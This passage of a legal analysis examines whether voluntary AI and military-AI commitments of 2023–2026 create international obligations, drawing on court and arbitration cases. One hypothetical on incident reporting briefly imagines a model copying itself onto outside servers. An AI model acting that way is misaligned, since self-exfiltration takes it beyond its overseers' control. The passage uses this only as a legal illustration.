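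The other main series of texts comes from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in the Netherlands in 2023. According to Sweijs and Romansky, critics of the first summit's call to action and of the Political Declaration objected mainly that neither defined "responsible AI". At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, about 35 of the roughly 85 states attending endorsed its principles, but the United States and China did not.

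The A Coruña principles affirm that people remain responsible for weapons that use AI. They also encourage clear chains of command, risk assessment, testing and training. The first point restates the law, because a state answers for the conduct of its armed forces whatever software they use. The others are mostly ways to comply with the law. Fewer than half of the participants endorsed the principles, so staying close to existing law does not guarantee that governments will sign.

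### Does any treaty require human control over a nuclear launch?

The UN General Assembly used a stronger verb for nuclear weapons in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The resolution "demands" that states maintain human control and oversight over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons until they have eliminated those weapons. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is still a recommendation.

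The resolution passed on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore institute, notes that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained.

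Some of the opponents had already made a similar promise. The resolution recalls that on 16 November 2024 the United States and China affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and that France and the United Kingdom have a similar long-standing policy. The scope of the resolution may explain part of the opposition. The US–Chinese statement concerns the decision to use a weapon, while the resolution covers the whole system that carries information and orders, so a government could honestly support the first and oppose the second. For example, if a program discards thousands of messages as irrelevant before an officer sees the rest, the officer still decides whether to launch, but it is debatable whether a human controls the system.

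American policy had also changed between the two countries' statement, made when Joe Biden was president, and the vote, held under Donald Trump. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States objected to a separate resolution on military AI, warning of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology. An objection like that applies to almost any UN text on AI, whatever its content.

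No treaty expressly requires a human to control the launch of a nuclear weapon. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 forbids its five nuclear powers from transferring their weapons, or control over them, to any recipient. But the treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and a government that runs a launch program itself has not transferred control to anyone else, so it would be hard to argue that the program is a recipient.

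A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union comes closer. Each side agreed to maintain and improve, as it considers necessary, its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. In 2007, India and Pakistan agreed on similar wording about nuclear accidents. A government that gave launch authority to software it knew to be unreliable could hardly claim to be carrying out such an agreement in good faith. But the wording lets each government choose its safeguards, so one that sincerely believed a machine would make fewer mistakes than a frightened officer could use the same clause to defend automation.

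The general rules on the use of force prohibit certain outcomes, but they do not settle who or what may order a strike. A launch caused by a false alarm would be unlawful whether an officer or a program ordered it, because the victim would be a state that had attacked nobody. A strike may not be clearly unlawful if a system launches it automatically after its sensors have confirmed nuclear explosions on the country's territory and it has lost contact with the leadership. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice could not conclude definitively whether their use would be lawful or unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of the state at stake.

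A legal adviser might defend the system on that basis, though many lawyers would disagree. If the adviser is right that such a strike could be lawful, the resolution adds to the law by forbidding the system. Someone who considers every nuclear strike unlawful would say that the ban on automatic launch forbids nothing that states were allowed to do.

The first version of the Political Declaration, in February 2023, also called for human control over decisions about using nuclear weapons. The November 2023 version left that sentence out. Resolution 80/23 later put the subject on the General Assembly's agenda for 2026.

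On 4 December 2026, the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons called on all nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under human control, according to *UN conference warns nuclear nations against AI use* (Lederer, 2026). They made the appeal at the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons' first review conference, which all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted. The treaty forbids its parties to have nuclear weapons, so the limit they sought would affect only other countries.

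Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit, addressed the same conference. In the Arms Control Association's *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), she accused the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of failing to meet their legal obligation on disarmament. On AI, she urged the delegates to make sure that "a human remains in the loop" and to demand that the five begin technical talks on the risks, but she did not accuse anyone of a breach. One would expect this approach from a campaigner asking for something the law does not yet require.

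### Guidelines for companies that build military AI

Most of the military texts address governments, but companies make many of the design decisions. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, Khotcholava (2026) argues that these decisions shape military AI long before anyone deploys it, and that states therefore need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is working on one, which its *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* (2026) presents as a practical, voluntary guideline.

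The guideline is part of a larger initiative. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reported on 20 October that UNIDIR was about to launch an international forum on military AI within a new centre that receives funding from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. Robin Geiss, who heads the institute, was vague about what the forum would do but more definite about the guideline, which is to follow international law and protect human rights. The institute planned to consult defence companies, software developers, subcontractors and investors that week.

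A guideline of this sort can spell out an existing legal duty for one party while going beyond the law for another. Suppose it calls for suppliers to make targeting software record which sensor produced each target. An officer could use that record to verify the target, so it gives the army one way to meet an existing duty. The supplier has no such duty under international law. By following the guideline, it would accept a design restriction that previously only its customer or its own government could have imposed.

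### The commitments side by side

The table compares each of the main commitments with the nearest legal duty. "None on companies" means that international law places no such duty on companies, though national law may well do so.

| Instrument | Addressee | Commitment | Nearest legal duty | Compared with existing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Declaration, 2026 | Developers | Means of shutting down models, including in training | None on companies; due diligence for states | Adds |
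| Paris Declaration | Developers | Disclose capabilities, limitations and known risks | None on companies | Adds |
| Paris Declaration | Developers | Support outside evaluation "where appropriate" | None on companies | Adds, with wide exceptions |
| Paris Declaration | States and companies | "Strict compliance" with nationally recognised standards | Due diligence for states; none on companies | Adds for companies; for states, restates if it means best efforts and otherwise adds |
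| Paris Declaration | States and companies | Improve incident reporting | States' duty to warn of known dangers | Rules nothing out; existing law may require more of states |
| Paris Declaration | States | Confidential channels for whistleblowers | Freedom of expression | Adds |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies | No model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds | None on companies | Adds |
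| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Companies | Make AI-generated content recognisable where feasible | None on companies | Adds |
| New Delhi Declaration, 2026 | Mainly states | Widen access to AI | No close equivalent | Rules nothing out |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | States | Appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to comply with the law | IHL; Article 36 for parties to Protocol I | Specifies |
| Political Declaration | States | Safeguards against failure, such as deactivation | Precautions in attack | Specifies for targeting systems, otherwise adds |
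| REAIM principles, 2026 | States | Human responsibility; testing and training | State responsibility; precautions in attack | Restates the first, mostly specifies the rest |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | Nuclear-armed states | Human control over nuclear command systems | Agreements on accidental use; rules on force | Adds, if some automatic launch could be lawful |

International law places very few direct obligations on companies, so almost any company commitment in these texts goes beyond it. Even a trivial promise would count as an addition. It is therefore more useful to judge how strict a company's commitment is by what it rules out than by whether it adds to the law. The Seoul thresholds can rule out an entire model, while the Paris wording on outside evaluation may not prevent a reluctant company from doing anything it wanted to do.

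For states, the last column is more informative. The military declarations mostly let governments choose their methods, and those provisions require no more than existing law does. Resolution 80/23 requires human control and allows no substitute, and its support came from countries without nuclear weapons. Governments do sometimes accept new limits, such as the Paris promise to whistleblowers, but a confidential reporting channel constrains a government far less than a restriction on its nuclear forces.

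## When does a commitment called voluntary bind a state anyway?

The Paris declaration's promise to offer whistleblowers confidential channels would legally bind nine governments if the declaration were a treaty, and its title does not settle whether it is. The Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation". Courts therefore ask whether the states intended to take on legal duties. They look for that intention in the text and the circumstances of its adoption, and give little weight to what a minister later says he intended.

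### A communiqué, some minutes and a declaration

In the 1970s Greece and Turkey disputed the seabed around Greek islands in the Aegean. On 31 May 1975 their prime ministers met in Brussels and gave the press a joint communiqué that nobody had signed or initialled. It said they had "decided" that the two countries should resolve their problems by negotiation and the seabed question through the International Court of Justice. Greece later took the dispute to the Court on its own, relying on that sentence. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was evidently not an agreement under international law.

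The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule that prevents a joint communiqué from being an international agreement, so it judged the one issued by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers on its "actual terms" and the "particular circumstances" in which they drew it up. Both counted against Greece, because Turkey had earlier spoken of going to court jointly, after talks, and the communiqué itself brought forward a meeting of experts. The judges found that the prime ministers had not promised to let either state bring the case alone, and by twelve votes to two they declined to hear it.

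In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the Court found an equally modest document binding. The two states disputed some islands and their sea border, and Saudi Arabia was mediating. In December 1990, the three foreign ministers signed minutes of their talks. The minutes gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a solution, after which the parties could take the matter to the Court. Qatar did so in July. Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to sign a legally binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution would not have let him conclude a territorial agreement that took effect immediately. The Court held that the minutes created rights and obligations because they listed commitments to which the parties had consented, rather than merely recording a discussion. It added that a minister who had signed such a text could not later say he had intended only a political understanding.

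A much more formal text failed the same test in 2015. In 2002 the foreign ministers of China and the Southeast Asian states had signed a Declaration on the Conduct of Parties in the South China Sea, in which they "undertake" to resolve their disputes through consultations and negotiations. When the Philippines began an arbitration over the sea, China did not take part, but it argued in a position paper that this undertaking was binding and ruled out arbitration. The tribunal accepted that the declaration had some features of a treaty, such as a preamble, signatures and references to "Parties". But much of it reaffirmed existing duties, it left a full code of conduct to be agreed later, and Chinese officials had themselves called it a political document. The tribunal concluded that the states had not meant it to bind.

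The minutes were binding, although they looked less like a treaty than the declaration did. They gave a court specific terms to apply, because they fixed a date and set out what either side could do after it passed.

A more recent dispute shows how few words it can take to bind a state. Under a 2024 agreement on asylum seekers, Britain was to pay Rwanda £50 million in April 2025 and another £50 million a year later. A new British government abandoned the scheme and, in a diplomatic note in November 2024, "respectfully" asked Rwanda to forgo the money. Rwanda replied the next day that the proposed arrangements were "acceptable". It withdrew its acceptance in February 2025, on the day Britain announced measures against it over the war in Congo, and later took Britain to arbitration.

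In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Rwanda v UK Award* (2026), Rwanda argued that its reply lacked the usual words of consent, such as a statement that the two notes recorded a joint understanding, and that Britain had called its own note "political". Britain pointed out that Rwanda had deleted a clause from an early draft saying the arrangement was not legally binding, and that the two governments had included such clauses in earlier texts they did not want to be binding. Arab News' *Britain will not have to pay Rwanda millions over asylum deal* reports that two of the three arbitrators found that Rwanda had agreed in the notes to give up the payments. The third dissented, so even specialists who had read every draft disagreed about what the exchange meant. It probably helped Britain that the notes concerned sums due under an existing treaty, whereas the Paris Declaration does not amend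 any treaty.

### What the International Law Commission has settled so far

Because such disputes recur, the International Law Commission took up "non-legally binding international agreements" in 2023. The Commission provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on 5 June 2026 and the matching chapter of its annual report on 27 July, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The conclusions are still at first reading, and the Commission may revise the wording.

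Under the general test in the fourth draft conclusion, whether an agreement binds depends on what its participants intended. If they did not state their intention expressly, a reader can establish it from "relevant elements", which must be assessed as a whole and case by case. The draft leaves the list of elements blank. Santalova, in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants*, expects Mathias Forteau, the French lawyer in charge of the topic, to propose a list in 2027 that is neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. Until then, lawyers take their indicators from judgments and the practice of foreign ministries.

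The fifth deals with disclaimers. If an agreement says that it is not legally binding, this is "normally sufficient" to show what the participants intended. Forteau had first proposed "sufficient" alone. Fife (2026), writing on behalf of the drafting committee in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, explains that it added "normally" because the rest of a text may contradict its disclaimer, for instance by sending disputes to a court. Some members feared that an unqualified rule would leave governments free to write a treaty in everything but name. Some also warned against inferring that a text without a disclaimer must be binding.

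The Commission has adopted very little on legal effects. Under its definition, a non-binding agreement does not "as such" create rights, obligations or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" allow for indirect effects. Santalova reports that members mentioned using these texts to interpret treaties and their role in forming custom, but were more cautious about whether good faith gives them any consequences. Forteau plans to propose conclusions on these questions in his next report.

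The definition covers only agreements between states, between international organisations, or between the two. Fife says the committee deliberately avoided wording that might have included private entities. So the draft conclusions can help with what nine governments agreed among themselves in Paris, but they do not cover what Microsoft or OpenAI promised.

### The usual indicators, and how Paris scores

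| Indicator | What suggests a binding agreement | Paris Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs | "Shall", "agree", "undertake" | "Commit" and "agree", but also "recognize" and "affirm" |
| Precision | A duty that a court could apply | Mostly vague; the whistleblower channels are an exception |
| Entry into force | A date or a condition | No clause |
| Registration | A plan to register the text with the United Nations | No clause |
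| Dispute settlement | A court, arbitration or formal consultations | No clause |
| Disclaimer | A deliberate decision to leave it out | No disclaimer |
| Who signs | People with authority to bind a state | Heads of state and government, beside chief executives |
| Handling by governments | Ratification, or legal claims based on the text | Published as a press release and a diplomatic statement |

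These indicators differ in weight. A clause on entry into force is strong evidence, since there is little reason to set a start date for a text with no legal effect. In *Somalia v. Kenya* (2017), the International Court of Justice treated a two-page "memorandum of understanding" as a treaty partly because it contained a clause bringing it into force on signature. Kenya had also registered it with the United Nations, and Somalia had waited almost five years to object.

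Failure to register an agreement is weak evidence that it isn't binding. The UN Charter requires states to register their treaties, but they sometimes forget or delay, and in *Qatar v. Bahrain* the International Court of Justice said that late registration has no effect on whether an agreement binds.

Verbs are weaker evidence of a binding commitment than they seem. "Undertake" is among the most solemn words in diplomacy, but it did not make the South China Sea declaration binding. "Commit" is common in both treaties and press releases, and the Paris text also uses it to introduce developers' promises. When the text says "we commit" on behalf of everyone who signed, the word must have a meaning that applies to both a chief executive and a prime minister, as a political or moral promise does.

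The list of signatories supports arguments both for and against treating the text as a treaty. A head of government can bind a state by signing, without producing written authority, so the nine leaders had the power to make a treaty in Paris. But they signed alongside parties that no treaty would include. The Prime Minister of Canada also lists four civil society signatories, among them LawZero, Yoshua Bengio's organisation, and the French research institute Ifri. A company's signature does not turn a document into a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice rejected Britain's argument that an oil concession between Iran and the Anglo-Persian Oil Company was also an agreement between the two governments. But a company's signature does not prevent states that sign the same document from binding one another, provided they show that they intend to.

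The Paris text does little to show that states intended to be bound. In Government.nl's version, the promises specific to the public side are made by "policy makers", a term that could include a member of parliament or a civil servant. A treaty drafter would have written "the Parties" or "each State" to make clear who owed the duty.

The best argument that the Paris text is binding is that it lacks a disclaimer. According to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration*, the New Delhi Declaration describes itself as voluntary and non-binding, so governments know how to add such a sentence to an AI text when they want one. Someone could infer from its absence that the Paris signatories wanted more than a political gesture. That inference would be credible if a government had struck a disclaimer from a draft, as Rwanda did. Without that kind of drafting history, the omission is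 weak evidence of what they intended, and it is normal in a summit text that leaders finish on the day.

A more careful version of the argument would claim that only one sentence of the declaration is binding. In that sentence, policy makers "commit to offer secure and confidential channels" to whistleblowers, which is specific enough for a judge to decide whether a state has done it. Some texts do mix binding and non-binding promises. Santalova mentions the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment, two regional codes on crime at sea that declare themselves non-binding except for one provision each. But those codes identify the binding provision. Nothing in the Paris declaration separates the whistleblower sentence from the vaguer ones around it, and it would be odd for nine leaders to make a treaty in one paragraph without saying so.

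The Paris Declaration therefore almost certainly does not bind any state as an agreement. Taken together, four features support this conclusion. The text does not provide for entry into force, it has no procedure for disputes, most of its promises lack definite content, and governments, companies and research institutes all sign it in the same way. Later conduct could still weaken that conclusion. A court would have to take it into account if Norway registered the text as a treaty and the other states stayed silent for years, or if France demanded compensation from Japan under it and Japan disputed only the facts.

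### When one state promises alone

A state can also bind itself without an agreement. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction and did not appear. But during 1974 its president, foreign minister and defence minister said publicly, several times, that the tests planned for that summer would be the last in the atmosphere. President Giscard d'Estaing said so at a press conference.

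In the *Nuclear Tests* judgments of December 1974, the International Court of Justice held that France was bound by its public statements that it would stop atmospheric nuclear tests. A public declaration about a factual or legal situation can create an obligation if the state intends to be bound by it, even if no other state accepts it or gives anything in return. Since France now had a duty to stop, the Court decided by nine votes to six that there was nothing left to rule on. It held that the declaration was binding because of good faith. The Court later said that good faith creates no obligation by itself, which is consistent with these judgments because the obligation came from France's promise and good faith explained why France had to keep it.

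An obvious weakness of the judgment is that no French minister had mentioned a legal obligation, and a government that had refused to come to court was unlikely to have intended one. The judges said that statements limiting a state's freedom should be interpreted restrictively, but they do not seem to have done so.

Later authorities narrowed the rule. In 1986 a chamber of the Court considered a press interview in which Mali's president had said that his government would accept a mediation commission's findings about its border with Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. The chamber found no binding promise because the two neighbours could have made an ordinary agreement, whereas France had been addressing the whole world and could hardly have signed a treaty with every state.

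In 2006 the International Law Commission condensed the case law into ten guiding principles. A declaration must be public and show a will to be bound. It must come from someone with the authority to bind the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority by virtue of their office. The declaration may be oral or written, and it may address one state or all of them. It creates obligations only if it is "stated in clear and specific terms", and if its scope is in doubt, it must be read narrowly. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily.

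*Bolivia v. Chile* (2018) shows how demanding the requirement of clear terms can be. Bolivia, which lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, argued that Chile had bound itself to negotiate about sovereign access to the Pacific. It relied on decades of diplomatic notes, joint declarations and statements by Chilean presidents and ministers. The Court examined each one and found no obligation, by twelve votes to three. Chile had repeatedly said that it was willing to negotiate, but the Court held that this did not commit it to do so. A joint declaration that the two presidents signed in 1975 was worded as a political document. The Court also found that the statements created no obligation when taken together.

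Each AI summit declaration refers to the ones before it. A government that has "reaffirmed its commitment" to safe AI at four meetings has not bound itself by repetition, although the repetition may affect whether a rule of customary international law forms.

The Paris Declaration therefore does not bind its signatories as a set of unilateral promises either. The nine leaders could have made an agreement about their joint project, as Mali and its neighbour could have, and most of their statements were less specific than France's in 1974.

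### What a head of government would have to say about AI

Norway would be bound if its prime minister told the UN General Assembly: "From 1 January 2028, Norway will not use any weapon that selects people as targets by itself. We give this undertaking to all states and accept it as an obligation under international law." The prime minister holds one of the three offices with authority to bind the state this way, the statement is public, it specifies what Norway will not do and from when, and the second sentence makes clear that Norway intends to be bound. Egypt did something similar in 1957, when it stated in its declaration on the Suez Canal that the declaration was an international instrument containing obligations, and registered it with the United Nations.

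Without the second sentence, the result is uncertain. *Nuclear Tests* would support treating the promise as binding, because France had said no more than that. A court that followed the 2018 approach would look harder for evidence that Norway meant to accept a legal duty rather than state a policy. It might also ask why Norway had not made its promise in the weapons talks in Geneva. Norway could fairly answer that the consensus rule there may leave a declaration to the world as the only way to make the promise.

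Two weaker versions would almost certainly not bind Norway. "Norway is committed to human control over weapons" does not identify anything Norway must stop doing. "Norway is ready to negotiate a ban" repeats Chile's position.

Real statements by leaders tend to resemble the weaker versions. The US–Chinese statement on nuclear weapons affirmed a need for human control without saying what either government would do. The American promise of April 2022 not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles came closer to binding the United States, because it named the conduct precisely. But it was announced by the vice-president, whose office is not on the Commission's short list, and the United States presented it as a norm of responsible behaviour, so it is better understood as a political commitment.

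A promise about companies would work differently. If a British prime minister promised that no developer in the country would train a frontier model without a way to shut it down, the duty would fall on Britain, not the developers. If Parliament refused to pass the necessary law, Britain would be in breach, and it could not use its constitution as an excuse, any more than Bahrain could.

A promise never to train a model above a certain size could become pointless or harmful as the technology changes, and the state could not simply drop it. Under the 2006 principles, whether a withdrawal is arbitrary depends on any terms the declaration contains about revocation, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. A leader making a binding promise about AI can therefore include revocation terms, such as an expiry date or a right to withdraw on a year's notice.

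## Can a non-binding commitment change what the law requires?

A declaration can affect the legal duties of states even if none of them meant it to be binding, because many duties depend on what states say and do later. Courts may use the declaration to interpret an older treaty, or to decide how much care a government should have taken. It may also become customary international law if states widely follow it in the belief that the law requires them to. Non-binding texts in other fields have had all of these effects, but the AI commitments of 2026 are still some way from doing so.

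### Interpreting an older treaty

Under Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention, anyone who interprets a treaty must take into account what its parties have since agreed about its meaning. Subparagraph (a) covers a later agreement between the parties on how to interpret or apply the treaty. Subparagraph (b) covers later practice in applying the treaty that establishes the parties' agreement on what it means.

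Suppose a treaty requires its parties to keep "effective control" of their armed drones. If all the parties jointly declare that control is effective only when an operator can call off an attack, subparagraph (a) applies. If they make no declaration, but each party fits its drones with an abort link and treats the link as a treaty requirement, subparagraph (b) applies.

An agreement on how to interpret a treaty "may, but need not, be legally binding", according to conclusions that the International Law Commission completed in 2018. The conclusions, which are annexed to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2019), explain a binding article but are not binding themselves.

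The International Law Commission (2018) notes in its commentary that its 1966 draft of subparagraph (b) used the word "understanding". The diplomats who finalised the Convention changed this to "agreement" only to stress that the parties had to share the understanding. The commentary also cites an arbitration between the United States and Britain over charges at Heathrow airport. The tribunal treated a memorandum of understanding as "a potentially important aid to interpretation", although the memorandum created no rights of its own.

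The International Court of Justice gave an example in its climate opinion of July 2025. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, states set out to hold global warming well below 2°C and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5°C. At later conferences in Glasgow and Dubai, the parties adopted decisions that focused on the lower figure. The Court treated these decisions as a subsequent agreement on what the treaty means, and concluded that 1.5°C is now the parties' primary temperature goal. This mattered in practice because the treaty obliges each state to prepare national climate plans, and the Court used that goal to assess what those plans must contain.

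A later agreement can therefore narrow the freedom a treaty leaves its parties. The Commission's seventh conclusion expressly covers "any scope for the exercise of discretion which the treaty accords to the parties". Under the test for classifying commitments, the set of designs and uses that the law allows can shrink, so a promise that went further than the law when governments made it may only restate the law ten years later, even without a new treaty.

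This has limits. The Commission presumes that parties who agree on a treaty's meaning intend to interpret it, not amend it, and it found no general recognition that states can amend a treaty by practice alone. The line between interpretation and amendment is hard to draw, but the climate case gives some idea of where it lies. The treaty already included the 1.5°C figure, so the parties could give it priority. A new limit of 1.2°C would have been much harder to call an interpretation.

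The parties must also have taken a position on what the treaty means. A practical arrangement that leaves the legal question open does not count. The weight of an agreement also depends partly on how clear and specific it is. Most AI declarations would not meet the first requirement, because a government that promises to "reinforce technical cooperation" has not taken a position on what a treaty means.

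### What the whaling case adds

The leading case on recommendations that only some parties support is the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). The 1946 whaling convention allows a government to license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan relied on this exception after accepting a moratorium on commercial whaling. Its second Antarctic research programme, which began in 2005, set annual targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

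Australia sued, arguing that the exception covered killing only when no other research method was available. It relied on resolutions and guidelines of the International Whaling Commission, the body in which the convention's parties meet. Australia argued that these amounted to a subsequent agreement under Article 31(3).

The judges thought that Australia overstated the legal significance of the resolutions. Many of them, including the strongest, had passed without the support of all the parties, notably Japan, so they could not show what the parties as a whole had agreed. The parties had adopted some other texts by consensus, but these only asked governments to consider whether non-lethal methods would work and did not require anyone to use them.

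Japan nevertheless lost the case, partly because of the resolutions. The International Court of Justice held that parties to the convention have a duty to cooperate with the Whaling Commission, and so should give "due regard" to its recommendations. Japan accepted this. During the hearings, a judge asked what analysis of non-lethal methods Japan had done before setting the number of whales to kill. Japan cited a single page summarising a disagreement among scientists about the previous programme, and an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after the new programme had started. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on other methods.

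This was one of several weaknesses in Japan's case, along with sample sizes it could not explain well. By twelve votes to four, the judges held that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and ordered Japan to revoke them. Japan could have rejected the recommendation on non-lethal methods, but only after considering it.

The duty to give due regard came from the whaling convention, which set up a commission with the power to make recommendations. No treaty obliges Norway to give due regard to the Seoul commitments or the Paris Declaration. A government that never considers them may be careless, but it has not broken a duty to cooperate with the body that wrote them.

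The requirement that all parties agree also limits what the autonomous weapons talks can do. The group in Geneva, which adopted its report by consensus in September 2026, is a body of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. But the detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, which has many more parties. The group's consensus can't establish an agreement among all the Protocol's parties unless those outside that consensus accept it too.

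Those states might accept it by saying nothing. In the *Beagle Channel* arbitration of 1977, between Argentina and Chile, the tribunal counted Argentina's silence against it, because Chile had openly exercised authority over the disputed islands and could only have done so on the basis of the two countries' 1881 boundary treaty. But silence has this effect only if the circumstances call for a reaction, and courts are reluctant to find that they do. In a later dispute between Botswana and Namibia over an island in the Chobe River, the International Court did not treat a state's failure to react to the findings of a joint team of experts as acceptance. Both sides had regarded the experts' work as preparation for a political decision. A party to Protocol I that took no part in the Geneva talks could say the same about the September report, which was drafted by experts for a conference of states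 that had yet to decide what to do with it.

When only some parties to a treaty share an interpretation, their conduct in applying the treaty can still serve as a supplementary aid to interpreting it under Article 32 of the Vienna Convention. That conduct carries less weight than it would if all parties shared the interpretation, and an interpreter may use it but doesn't have to.

### Raising the standard of care

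A declaration can influence what counts as due diligence without unanimous support. Judges need some source for deciding what reasonable care is, and international standards are an obvious one, whether or not they are binding.

The Seabed Disputes Chamber described the mechanism in its 2011 opinion on states that sponsor deep-sea mining companies. It called due diligence "a variable concept", because measures that are careful enough today may fall short once science or technology advances. The International Seabed Authority's 2000 rules on mining nodules (lumps of metal ore on the ocean floor) did not mention "best environmental practices", but its 2010 rules on another type of deposit did. The Chamber inferred that states had become convinced of the need for best practices in general, so states sponsoring nodule mining should apply them too.

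Both sets of mining rules are binding, so they show only that a standard can spread from one binding text to another. The precautionary approach, however, started in the non-binding Rio Declaration. The mining rules made it an obligation, and the Chamber then applied it to sponsoring states even where those rules do not apply.

In *Pulp Mills* (2010), Argentina argued before the International Court of Justice that Uruguay had not properly assessed the environmental effects of a large mill it had authorised on the river the two countries share. Argentina cited principles on environmental assessment that the UN Environment Programme had published in 1987. The Court held that the principles did not bind either country, but that both had to take them into account because their river treaty referred to the guidelines of international technical bodies.

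This did little for Argentina, because the principles asked only for a level of detail in proportion to the likely effects and did not list what an assessment must contain. The Court therefore left the content to each state. It was much firmer on whether a state must make an assessment at all. It said the practice had gained so much acceptance that general international law may now require one whenever an industrial project risks significant harm across a border. A state that skipped the assessment would not have exercised due diligence.

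A non-binding standard can also protect the state that follows it. The Court judged the mill's technology against a European Commission document on the best available techniques for making pulp and paper. Neither country belongs to the European Union, but both had referred to the document as the industry standard. The Court found no evidence that the mill's discharges failed to meet that standard. It held that Uruguay had not breached its duty to prevent pollution, although it had breached its duty to notify Argentina in time.

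The Court made the broadest general statement on this point in its 2025 climate opinion. It included international standards among the factors that determine whether a state has been diligent, and accepted that these standards may come from binding or non-binding norms, such as decisions of treaty conferences and recommended technical practices. It also said that the diligence required depends on a state's capabilities and the available science. An advisory opinion does not bind states, but governments will find it hard to argue in a later case that judges should disregard a standard simply because it is voluntary.

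### Could AI testing standards do the same?

The Paris signatories want to produce standards that could be used this way. According to Government.nl's text, their common framework would include shared technical standards, evaluation tools and methods. They also plan a public repository that could hold protocols for red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. They name a network of government bodies that measure and evaluate advanced AI, and this network could make results comparable between countries.

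Suppose that in 2028 this network publishes a test of whether a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Thirty governments, including the United States and China, then require developers to run it before release. Another government lets a company release a powerful model without a comparable test, and somebody uses it to start an outbreak that spreads abroad. If due diligence covers AI at all, a court would probably take the test as good evidence of what a careful government does. That government could reply that it used a different method that worked just as well, but it would have to show this, much as Japan had to explain its choice of methods.

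Vagueness would weaken the standard, as Argentina discovered, and so would tying it to existing practices. The Paris promise on outside evaluation has both problems. It is so heavily qualified that a judge would have almost nothing to measure a government against, and it is tied to what companies already do, so it cannot raise the level of care.

Another problem is that AI tests go out of date quickly. Environmental assessments have changed slowly since 1987, while a test that could tell dangerous models from harmless ones in 2026 may no longer do so by 2028. A court should apply the standard in force when the state had to act, and the state could fairly argue that experts already doubted the test by then. Standards for a process might last longer than standards for a score. A requirement to have an independent team try to misuse the model before every major release will probably make sense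 for longer than a list of 500 questions.

AI companies help to write the standards they will have to meet. Critics could also object to this, and it is a good reason to examine a standard's content, but it doesn't disqualify the standard. The judges in the pulp mill case accepted a document as the industry standard because both sides accepted it. It would weaken a standard more if the governments that host the developers refused to endorse it, or endorsed it and then never applied it.

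The standard would also require more of some countries than of others. Sierra Leone signed in Paris, but nobody would expect it to run the tests that Britain can. It might meet its duty by relying on another country's published results.

Standards for reporting incidents may become law more easily than standards for testing models. States already have a duty to warn one another of some known dangers, but they have no agreed list of AI dangers and no deadline for reporting them. If most states with AI developers agreed that a model copying itself onto outside servers is a serious incident, and usually told affected states within three days, a state that waited six weeks would struggle to defend the delay.

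### Turning into custom

Custom is the most powerful of the possible effects and the hardest to achieve, because it can bind states that neither joined a treaty nor endorsed a declaration. The Commission also finished its conclusions on identifying custom in 2018, and the UN General Assembly's *Identification of customary international law* (2019) reproduces them. A lawyer has to prove the two elements of custom, general practice and *opinio juris*, separately.

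A practice is general if it is widespread, representative and consistent. It can consist of words as well as deeds, and includes laws, diplomatic letters and court decisions. There is no minimum period, but the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* stresses that some time must pass and that there is no "instant custom". It also gives particular importance to states that the rule especially concerns. Establishing a rule on navigation, for example, requires looking at what coastal states and states with merchant fleets do. For frontier models, these states would include those where the main developers train them, above all the United States and China, which matter here because they host the developers rather than because they are powerful.

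*Opinio juris* requires states to follow a practice because they believe that the law obliges or entitles them to. Governments consistently roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, as the Commission notes, but presidents have no legal right to them.

A new rule can form even though the first states to follow it could not correctly have believed that it was already law. In practice, a state often makes a legal claim before it has good authority for it, and others accept or copy it. In 1945, for example, President Truman claimed for the United States the natural resources of the continental shelf off its coast. Other countries soon made similar claims, and within a generation the International Court of Justice described Truman's proclamation as the starting point of the law on the subject. But every coastal state could profit from making such a claim. States would not profit in the same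 way from accepting a duty to control their own AI companies, so that duty would probably spread more slowly.

### Complying without accepting a duty

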